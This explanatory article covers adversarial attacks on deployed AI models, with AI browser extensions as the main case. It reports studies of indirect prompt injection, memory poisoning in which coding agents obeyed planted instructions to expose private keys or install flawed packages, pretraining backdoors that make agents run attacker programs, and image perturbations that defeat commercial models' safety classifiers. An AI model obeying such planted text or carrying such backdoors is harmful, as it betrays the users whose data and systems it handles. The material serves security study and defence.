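# Adversarial inputs to deployed AI models, with browser extensions as the main case

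## Adversarial inputs and AI browser extensions

An adversarial input is content that someone crafts to make a deployed AI model produce an output its makers or users do not want. A deployed model is one that has finished training and is in use. The content may be a picture, a sentence in a product review or the wording of a whole web page. The attacker supplies only the input and does not break into the computer that runs the model or change its program, so the model runs as usual.

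Web browsers now hold many such models, mostly in extensions, which are small programs that people install to change how a browser works. An AI extension passes page content to an AI model and shows or acts on the result. Some recognise advertisements by their appearance and hide them. Others summarise articles, answer questions about a page or fill in forms. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular AI assistants from Google's Chrome Web Store, with between 30,000 and 4 million installs each. Nearly all the text and images these products process come from people the user has never met.

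*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI models into predictive and generative (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A predictive model assigns a label or a number to its input. A classifier, for instance, picks one label from a fixed set, such as "advertisement" or "not advertisement". A generative model produces new content. Those in extensions are mostly large language models, which write text a fragment at a time. If software connects that text to the browser's controls, the model can also choose actions. A browser agent is a model connected in this way, which reads pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user.

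Attacks on classifiers and language models have different names. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that an attacker has changed slightly, so that a classifier errs while a person notices little or nothing. It is the usual tool of an evasion attack, which alters the input to a trained model but not the model itself. Poisoning attacks instead corrupt the training. For language models in a browser, the main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to break its own rules.

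### Errors, bugs and malicious extensions

A summariser that garbles a railway timetable because the layout is unusual has made an ordinary error. Vassilev and colleagues leave such errors out of their taxonomy because nobody caused them deliberately. An attack could produce the same garbled output, and a user often could not tell which had happened. The distinction still matters when judging a product, because an error rate measured on ordinary pages is an average over pages that nobody designed to cause failure. An attacker needs only one page that causes failure, and can show it to every visitor.

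A software bug is a fault in code that a programmer wrote. Google's *Content scripts*, part of the documentation for Chrome developers, warns against code that takes text from a page and runs it as a program, since a hostile page could supply the program. The programmer can fix this by using a function that treats the text only as data. An adversarial input exploits behaviour that a model learned from examples, so there is usually no faulty line to replace. The distinction is not absolute, however. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a decades-old kind of bug in which a database executes a visitor's text as a command.

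In other cases, the extension's own developer is the attacker. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) examined 5,551 extensions with AI-related words in their names or descriptions, all released between January and mid-September 2025, and found 154 previously unreported malicious ones, or nearly 3 percent. These extensions steal data or redirect traffic, and their AI may be only bait. With an adversarial input, by contrast, the extension is honest and works as its developer intended, and a third party attacks through the content it reads.

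### The parts of an AI extension

Every Chrome extension has a manifest, a file in which the developer declares what the extension may do. The most important entries here are host permissions, which name the websites whose pages the extension may read and change. If an extension requests access to all sites, Chrome shows a warning at installation. Google's *Declare permissions and warn users* gives its wording as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". According to a Google help page, this covers every page the user visits, including, for example, their bank account. Developers can instead choose activeTab, a narrower permission that gives temporary access to the open tab when the user invokes the extension.

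An extension reads a page through a content script, a piece of JavaScript that it inserts into the page. The script can read and change the Document Object Model (DOM), the structured version of the page that the browser holds in memory. Chrome runs content scripts in what Google calls an "isolated world", so the page's own scripts cannot tamper with their variables. However, content scripts and the page's scripts share the DOM, so the isolation protects a content script's code but not the text it reads.

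A second component, the service worker, runs in the background with wider powers. The content script sends it messages, and it handles tasks such as contacting a server.

The language model behind an extension usually runs on a remote server. Nine of the ten extensions that Vekaria and colleagues audited sent the user's query and its context first to the extension company's server, which then called a language model. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, contacted OpenAI's service directly from the browser through the user's own account. A model can also run on the user's device. Google's *Summarize with built-in AI* (2024) describes a summariser, available since Chrome 138, that uses Gemini Nano, a small language model that Chrome downloads once. The computer needs 22 gigabytes of free storage, and either a graphics processor with more than 4 gigabytes of memory or 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory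 and four processor cores. A local model can keep private text away from a company's server, but an attacker's words on a web page reach it as easily as they reach a remote model.

Extensions differ in how they use the model's output. Many show it in a sidebar, where the user can read it and decide whether to believe it. Others enter it into a form or turn it into clicks, and the user may not get a chance to check it first.

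### One summary, from page to output

Suppose a reader opens a travel blog's article about a mountain path and clicks "summarise". The blogger wrote the article, other walkers left the comments beneath it, and an advertising company supplies the panel at the side.

Before the extension does anything, the page already contains text by strangers, here the blogger and the commenters, and any other extension with permission for the site may have edited the page. This mixture is normal on the web. Vekaria and colleagues tested ten assistants on sites including Reddit, Amazon and YouTube, where users and sellers supply much of the text.

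The content script now gathers what it will send, which varies considerably between products. In the audit, the assistant Harpa took the full DOM on all 20 test sites, while TinaMind captured only part of the page, apparently whatever was in view. The script may miss the advertising panel if the panel sits in a frame, a separate document displayed inside the page, because the script runs in frames only if the developer chooses to enable that. If the blogger pastes an advertisement straight into the article, the script treats it like any other page text.

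An extension may also send the model text that the reader cannot see. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a test page with six instructions for AI assistants, most of them invisible to a human visitor. Four of the six came through as ordinary page text because the text extractors Saxton tried take words from the page's code and ignore the styling that determines what a person sees. This is one person's experiment on a personal blog, but the explanation applies to any tool that collects text in the same way. Google's sample code for the Chrome summariser also passes on an article's underlying markup rather than the text as displayed. A tool that worked from a screenshot would have different weaknesses.

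Perplexity's extension instead sent the page's address to its server, which fetched the page itself. The server couldn't reach pages behind a login, which is good for privacy. However, the model received whatever the website sent to that server, and a website can send different content to different visitors.

The service worker may then add material from elsewhere. Four of the ten assistants sent the user's earlier chat history to their servers, and two retained a conversation after the user moved to a different page, so text a stranger wrote on one page could remain in the conversation after the user left it. During web searches, Monica, Sider and Merlin also passed on Google's results, which contain titles and snippets from pages the user had not opened. Sider and Copilot answered searches automatically, without a click on the extension. The audit dates from March 2025 and these products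 change often, so the range of designs matters more than the details.

On the server, the extension company adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Harpa's, for example, told the model not to guess and not to invent links. The model therefore receives the developer's instructions, the reader's request, the article and the comments as one long text. Developers can put labels between these parts. But as Vassilev and colleagues point out, language models have no separate channels for data and instructions, which underlies many of the security weaknesses in applications built on them.

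Finally, the extension displays the summary under its own logo, often without showing which parts came from the blogger and which from a commenter. A browser agent's output may instead be a click that opens another page, whose content goes into the next round of input.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another website's content. Suppose the reader of the travel blog is also logged in to a bank in another tab. Without the policy, a script on the blog could have the browser use that login to request the bank's page, then copy the balance. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as HTTP or HTTPS), host and port number. All three must match, so even the HTTP and HTTPS versions of one site count as different origins. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* states the aim as letting people visit untrusted sites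 without interference in their sessions with honest ones, and *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) set out the definition of an origin as an internet standard. The policy restricts reading much more than sending. The blog may link to the bank, and may even submit a form to it, because a ban on all sending would also ban links. web.dev's *same origin policy*, a guide for developers, makes a similar distinction between embedding another site's content, which browsers generally allow, and reading it, which they block. An advertiser's frame can therefore appear inside the blog without the blog's scripts being able to read its contents.

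An AI extension with permission for all sites is not bound by this arrangement. The user has allowed it to run its content script in both the blog's tab and the bank's. The blog still cannot read the bank's page, but the extension can read both pages, and it passes what it reads to a model that may process the text as instructions.

### Who attacks, with what aim and what knowledge

The owner of a website controls everything on it, including hidden text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with concealed text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An advertiser controls less space but appears on many sites at once, and has an obvious motive to attack a model that blocks ads. Someone who posts a comment may control only a few lines, but those lines can appear on a site the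 user has good reason to trust, so it is hard to guard against commenters by avoiding disreputable pages. The attacker can also be another extension. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one such attack, BragJack, on the AI assistants of several browsers.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into four classes. An attack on availability stops others from getting timely use of the system, for example through a page that makes a summariser return nothing. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, for example by getting a classifier to label an advertisement as ordinary content or a summariser to praise a hotel that the article criticised. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, which may concern the model or its training data but, in an extension, may equally be the email or medical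 record open in the browser. The last class, misuse, applies only to generative AI and means getting round the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on it, typically by a jailbreak. Since a jailbreaker is normally the user, the first three aims matter most when the attack arrives in a web page. These aims can also overlap. If an agent obeys a stranger's instruction to collect and send off a user's details, the attack has compromised both the agent's integrity and the user's privacy.

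Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call anything in between "gray-box", as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say white-box attacks are of interest because they test a system against the worst case.

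The worst case, in which the attacker has a copy of the model, is sometimes realistic for extensions, because anyone who installs an extension with a small classifier inside it can study that classifier. A model on a company's server is better hidden, but outsiders can still learn something about it. Vekaria and colleagues watched the traffic from their own browser to learn which model each extension was requesting, and they could read several of the system prompts. An attacker can also install the same product and test pages on it privately before showing one to anyone else.

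## How attacks at deployment differ from attacks on training

An attacker who wants a model to make a particular mistake can poison its training before release or choose its input after release. A user may see the same wrong output either way, but the two attacks require different access and different fixes.

### What the attacker must control

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker may have against a predictive model. An attacker who controls the training data can insert or modify some of the examples from which the model learns. An attacker who controls the model can change its parameters directly. Control of the "testing data" means control of the inputs the model receives once it is in use. An attacker may also be able to modify source code, including the open-source libraries a training program depends on, or may have query access, which is all a black-box attacker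 has. The remaining entry, the "label limit", is a restriction: in some attacks, the attacker has to work with labels that other people choose for the training examples.

Data poisoning relies on control of the training data. If the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, the attack is called clean-label poisoning, and it is harder to spot because every example has the correct label. Model poisoning alters the model's parameters instead. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it is most common in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and an attacker can send a harmful update from one of them, and in the supply chain, where a supplier can add malicious code to a model before passing it on. An extension developer who downloads a ready-made classifier is exposed to any tampering by its supplier.

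Evasion attacks and indirect prompt injection require only control of the testing data. On the web, even a commenter controls some of that data.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted during training that appears when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the testing data. The attacker must first teach the model to respond to the trigger, and later put the trigger in the model's input. Until then, the model behaves normally, so a developer who tests it on ordinary inputs will probably find nothing wrong. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by controlling the source code, particularly when a company outsources its training.

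### One advertisement, attacked both ways

A publisher that wants its advertisements to get past a visual ad blocker could attack the blocker's classifier during training or after release. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2019) discusses both routes. One of the ad blockers it covers is Sentinel, an Adblock Plus project that learned to find advertisements from screenshots of Facebook feeds that volunteers contributed. The publisher could join the volunteers and submit images that teach the classifier to ignore any advertisement bearing a certain mark, then put the mark on its own advertisements. Or it could wait for the release and alter each advertisement slightly until the classifier no longer recognises it. Tramèr and colleagues tested the second route on seven ad detectors, with success rates at or near 100 percent. They described the first route, known as poisoning, but did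 not test it, so the evidence for it is weaker.

A publisher that poisons training data has to start early, because the submitted images have no effect until the developer trains a model on them and ships it. The publisher also cannot be sure that the developer will use the images. In Sentinel's case, it would not have controlled their labels, which came from existing lists of ad-blocking rules. An altered advertisement, by contrast, works from the first page view, and the publisher can test it beforehand on its own copy of the ad blocker.

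A backdoor would last longer than an altered advertisement. It is stored in the classifier's parameters, so every copy contains it, and it would also work with later advertisements. An altered advertisement leaves the classifier unchanged, so the attack ends when the publisher takes the advertisement down, although others can still exploit the same weakness.

The two kinds of attack also affect different people. Everyone who installs the ad blocker gets the poisoned classifier. If the poisoning merely makes it less accurate, the ad blocker works less well for all of them on every site they visit, whereas a backdoor affects only those who come across the mark. An altered advertisement affects only visitors to the pages that carry it, though for a large advertising network that may still be many people. The difference can be greater with language models, because many products often use the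 same model and poisoning it would affect them all.

To repair a poisoned classifier, the developer has to find the bad examples, remove them and retrain. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the developer cannot tell malicious contributions from genuine ones, whereas maintainers of an ordinary list of blocking rules can read a proposed rule before accepting it. The developer can respond to altered advertisements by collecting those already in circulation and retraining on them, but retraining takes much more work than generating a new alteration, so the publisher can make another. Poisoning is thus harder to find than adversarial inputs, but removing it can fix the problem, whereas removing one adversarial input does not stop others.

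### The 250-document experiment

Large language models are first pretrained on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so in principle an attacker can poison the training data by adding harmful text to it. Earlier studies of this risk usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

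Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

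The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and training on more than twenty times as much clean text did not prevent it.

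Souly and colleagues got much the same result with a different backdoor, which made an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The result also held in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that shapes a finished model's behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

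The 250-document result is for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and does little damage. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw language model into a commercial assistant. In the English-to-German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as getting past safety guardrails.

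The researchers also placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, but Anthropic considers getting material into that data an attacker's main difficulty. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. At deployment the attacker moves last. Once the ad blocker's developer releases a classifier, the publisher can study it for as long as it wants.

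### Follow-ups in 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a stranger's web comment is to end up in training data by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training, 3.4 percent had comments. When the researchers replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text, 71.9 percent of it survived text extraction. Of that, 5.5 percent passed the filters that remove low-quality pages.

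0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If about 0.13 percent of targeted pages reach the final data, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents there would have to target roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, to allow for a lower rate of inclusion. They posted nothing on real websites, and they based their estimate on a single, openly published filtering process, so a company with stricter filters might let in far less. They also found that advertisements from automated ad networks do not get into the data, because the archive saves a page's code before the advertisement loads. Advertising slots are therefore poorly suited to poisoning a language model, although they are a good place to attack an ad blocker at deployment.

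Even when poisoned data gets into a training set, its effect may not last. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1 percent of the text favoured one company over a rival. Pretraining raised the largest model's preference for that company by 19 percentage points, but fine-tuning on clean data cut the increase to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept more of the bias, with the increase falling from 18.6 points to 7.4.

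*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with size. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. When the trigger was an ordinary company name in a file path, the attack succeeded on 13.1 percent of test prompts in the smallest model and 92.7 percent in the largest. The models had 32 attempts at each prompt, and a single attempt that produced the command counted as a success, so the rates for one attempt would be lower. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, so such tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

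The two findings may not conflict, because Graf and colleagues tried to instil a general preference, mostly through sample questions and answers, while Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command. When they used sample conversations instead of prose that stated the association as fact, their success rate on the largest model fell from 92.7 to 3.2 percent.

The requirement that an attacker control both training and testing data is easier to meet when a backdoor's trigger occurs naturally, because the victim can supply it. The attacker then can't choose when the backdoor activates. A rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page, had a success rate of only 10.5 percent in the largest model. The company name was much more effective, and it came from the victim's own request.

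Hu and colleagues' main result used far more than 250 documents, since 0.1 percent of their training text is about 500,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' rate of inclusion, someone relying on web comments would have to target several hundred million pages to plant that many. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate fell to 1.4 percent, though this was a single training run. Both teams worked with models far smaller than those behind commercial assistants. For an ordinary user of an AI extension, hostile text on a page is the more immediate risk, because the attacker doesn't have to hope that a crawler collects the text or wait for the next model.

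### Text that stays in an assistant's memory

Some assistants save notes about the user, such as preferences or past decisions, and load them at the start of later sessions. If an attacker's text gets into the notes, it can influence the assistant long after the user has closed the page it came from. This is still an attack at deployment because the model's parameters have not changed, but it persists in a way that resembles poisoning.

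*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026) compares prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a hostile script runs in the browser of someone visiting a legitimate site. In the "reflected" form, the script works only in the visit that delivers it. In the "stored" form, the site saves the script and serves it to later visitors. An ordinary prompt injection resembles the reflected form, and one that reaches an assistant's memory resembles the stored form.

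The University of Washington team tested two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each with two models. They built a workspace for a fictional user and planted a hostile instruction in one of the files that serve as the agent's memory. They then gave the agent an ordinary task and recorded whether it followed the instruction. The three instructions tested were to add code that displays the user's private login key, to install a version of a software package with known security flaws, and to recommend a particular credit card. The table shows the share of ten trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

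| Agent and model | Display private key | Install flawed package | Recommend credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

GPT-5.2's zero for the flawed package understates how vulnerable the model was, because it accepted the instruction, copied it into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package. The instructions were also in different files, so the columns do not show which aim is easiest to achieve. Ten trials give only a rough figure. When the team repeated the private-key test with Haiku 4.5 as part of a longer sequence, the rate in the first session was 60 percent instead of 80.

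In the longer sequences, the agent worked on one task, then on an unrelated one, then on another that could set off the planted instruction. Haiku 4.5's rate of obeying the instruction rose from 60 percent in the first session to 100 percent in the last. Gadgil and colleagues attribute this to the code it had already written, which made the same code look normal the next time. Opus 4.7 refused to display the key in every session, but it left the instruction in the file in all ten sequences, where a weaker model might later obey it. GPT-5.2 avoided that risk by deleting the instruction every time, and GPT-5.5 did so in eight sequences out of ten.

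This assumes that the hostile text is already in memory, for example because the user copied a configuration from a forum without noticing the text in it. In early trials, Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its own memory files by showing it outside content. However, *InjecMEM* (2026) reports an attack on agents' memory systems in which a single interaction steered later responses towards an output chosen in advance. The two studies used different memory systems, so the difficulty of getting hostile text into memory probably depends on how a product selects what to save. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test for agents with lasting memory, therefore measures separately whether an agent encounters an instruction, whether it keeps it, and whether it later acts on it.

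This evidence is indirect for users of AI extensions, since Gadgil and colleagues tested programming agents in an artificial workspace. In the audit by Vekaria and colleagues, two assistants carried a conversation over from one page to the next, which is a short-lived version of the same problem. A poisoned memory normally harms one user, or the few people who share a workspace, and can be repaired by deleting a few lines of text, without retraining. But somebody has to notice those lines first, and people seldom reread their assistant's notes.

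Some experimental systems have almost no separation between deployment and training. A September 2026 study by Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno, included in the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's project list, *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, examined programming agents that modify themselves to do better on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. A poisoned benchmark gave several of these research systems a tendency to write insecure code, which then appeared in unrelated tasks.

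## How small changes to an input fool a classifier

An attacker without access to a model's training data can still look for inputs that the trained model gets wrong. For image classifiers, these inputs often differ only very slightly from pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, x, giving the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. (A colour picture has three numbers per pixel.) Suppose the correct label is y and the classifier C gets it right, so C(x) = y. The attacker adds a second list, δ, which contains a small change for each number. The result is an adversarial example if

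C(x + δ) ≠ y, with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε.

The limit ε is the attacker's budget. A limit on the largest change to any single value is called an ℓ∞ bound. Ordinary digital images store brightness in 255 steps, and tests using this bound often set ε at 4/255 or 8/255, which lets each value move by up to four or eight steps. The main alternative, an ℓ2 bound, limits the overall length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change.

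The budget is a rough way to require that a person notice little or nothing. Moving a picture one pixel to the left can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, although hardly anyone would see the difference. A test result for a given ε covers only changes within that limit, but an attacker on the web can make others.

An attacker can find effective changes with the same mathematics used to train the classifier. Training software measures the classifier's error with a number called the loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low score. It then calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. Instead of guessing which changes will work, an attacker with white-box access can hold the parameters fixed and calculate the gradient for the pixels. This gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase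 the loss, and how steeply the loss would rise.

### The linear case in numbers

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "advertisement" if the picture's score is above zero. The picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.01.

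In the worst case, every change pushes the score in the same direction. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones, and the score falls by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The sum of n random steps typically grows with the square root of n, so the score moves by about

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

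Each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, but the chosen changes have 100 times the effect of the random ones. The ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be 10 for a picture of 100 pixels and 1,000 for a picture of a million. In the three dimensions of everyday experience, the ratio is less than 2, which may be why the result seems surprising. Because of this difference, a classifier can handle random noise well, such as grain in a photograph, and still be easy to attack.

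Whether a shift of 1.0 changes the label depends on the original score. An advertisement that scores 0.6 can fall to −0.4 and escape detection, but one that scores 3 would still be detected. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general rule for linear classifiers: the change needed is just longer than the score divided by the length of the list of weights. Here the weights have a length of 1, so a change of length 0.6 can bring the first advertisement to the boundary. For comparison, a uniformly mid-grey picture of this size has a length of 50.

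### Why classifiers have this weakness

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples fool deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of calculation, because the networks respond to small changes much as a linear classifier would. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. When Szegedy and co-workers first described adversarial examples in these networks, researchers had suspected almost the opposite, that the networks were too irregular or had memorised their training data.

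The evidence came from models that are tiny by today's standards. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s got 1.6 percent of ordinary digits wrong and 99 percent of altered ones. A deeper network that recognised all ten digits got 89.4 percent of altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The budget was 0.25, much larger than in current tests, but people could still read the digits. As the arithmetic above would predict, training the network on digits with random noise hardly helped, and it still got 86 to 90 percent of altered digits wrong.

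Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why a trained classifier puts the boundary between two labels so close to ordinary pictures. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points to experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable to adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples arise when the boundary runs close to the data, however many pixels there are. If every pixel in the example above became four identical ones with the same weight, the worst-case shift would grow from 1.0 to 4.0, but the advertisement's score would also grow, from 0.6 to 2.4, so the attacker would be no better off.

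*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that small changes can fool a classifier because training rewards it for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see that pattern. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, the paper defines a feature as a function g that turns a picture x into a number. A feature is useful if y × g(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each picture. Some features are useful but not robust. They make a classifier more accurate on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make them predict the wrong label with changes that a person would miss.

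"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the small changes that fool a classifier contain real information about the classes. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each training photograph was altered slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like photographs with the wrong labels. A fresh classifier trained only on this set still labelled 63.3 percent of unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. In a harder version, all the photographs of one class received the same wrong label, so anything visible in them pointed to the wrong answer. The fresh classifier still reached 43.7 percent. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so they must have contained real information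 about the classes.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and got accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 percent. They also altered images in ways that fooled one classifier but not others trained in the same way from different random starting points. Classifiers trained on these images did no better than guessing, at 11.3 and 7.8 percent, so these alterations seem to exploit a quirk of one model. By their measure, such quirks accounted for about 40 percent of successful attacks on an ordinary classifier at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2 percent at 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes, and at the larger budget their explanation accounts for nearly all successful attacks, at least on CIFAR-10.

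Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They rebuilt the training photographs to contain mainly robust features, and found that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the classifier got 42.2 percent of attacked photographs right at 3/255, compared with 3.7 percent for an ordinary one, but only 2.0 percent at 8/255. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had already questioned whether the fragile patterns are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues supposed, and took a similar shortfall as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues interpret the shortfall differently, because they found that the classifier had gone back to using fragile patterns, which the rebuilt photographs still contained.

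Another explanation is geometric and applies to any model. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lies on. They proved that the classifier's error rate limits how far the average point can be from the nearest error, and the networks they trained came close to that limit.

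A classifier whose inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere would have to be almost perfect to be safe from small changes. Suppose it is wrong on 0.1 percent of the sphere's surface, and all the errors lie in one round patch, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from everything else. On an ordinary sphere, the average distance along the surface to the patch is about 1.5 times the radius. In 10,000 dimensions it is about 0.03 times the radius, because almost the whole surface lies close to any given equator, and so does the edge of the patch. The distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, as *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarises the result.

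Photographs do not lie on spheres, however, so it is unclear how much of the result applies to them. Some defended classifiers misclassify many ordinary photographs but still withstand attacks on most of the ones they classify correctly, at the usual perturbation budgets. The error rate alone therefore does not determine how close the mistakes are to correctly classified images. Of the three explanations, the one based on predictive patterns has the most direct support from real images. It also explains why one adversarial example often fools several models.

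### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example transfers if it was made for one model and also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues found that different models often gave such an example the same wrong label. When their deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. Random flaws in individual models would not easily explain this agreement. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to models learning similar weights when trained on the same task.

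Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile patterns. They trained five network designs on the dataset in which each class had a consistent wrong label. The designs that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples.

Transfer helps a black-box attacker, who cannot calculate the target's gradient. The attacker could send the target many slightly different inputs and watch how its output changes, but this takes time and the operator may notice. Transfer lets the attacker develop the image on a substitute model and send the target only the finished version. Keeping a classifier's parameters on a server is therefore weaker protection than it seems.

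The problem extends to multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only three openly available image models to alter photographs, aiming to make commercial systems describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. A separate language model scored the similarity between each description and the same system's description of the chosen scene from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. At a budget of 16/255, the average success rate on ten commercial models was 77.1 percent.

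The average success rate across six commercial models fell from 81.4 percent at a budget of 16/255 to 67.3 percent at 12/255 and 47.7 percent at 8/255. At the smallest budget, rates ranged from 25 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 59 percent for Qwen 3.5, with GPT-5.4 at 52 percent and Claude 4.6 at 40 percent. Newer models have come out since, but the trend gives little reason to expect them to be immune. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not reliably protect it. Against GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64 percent without reasoning to 70 percent with high reasoning.

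Nie and colleagues also used two of these models as classifiers, asking them whether a picture contained unsafe material such as violence. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3 percent of the unsafe pictures before they were altered and 9.1 percent afterward. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7 to 1.0 percent. A developer who replaces a small classifier with a large general-purpose model is therefore still exposed to adversarial examples.

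### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered pictures with their correct labels. Written as a formula, it looks for the parameters θ that achieve

minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss. The inner part finds the worst change for each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to get even those pictures right. The worst changes depend on the current parameters, so the software has to look for new ones throughout training.

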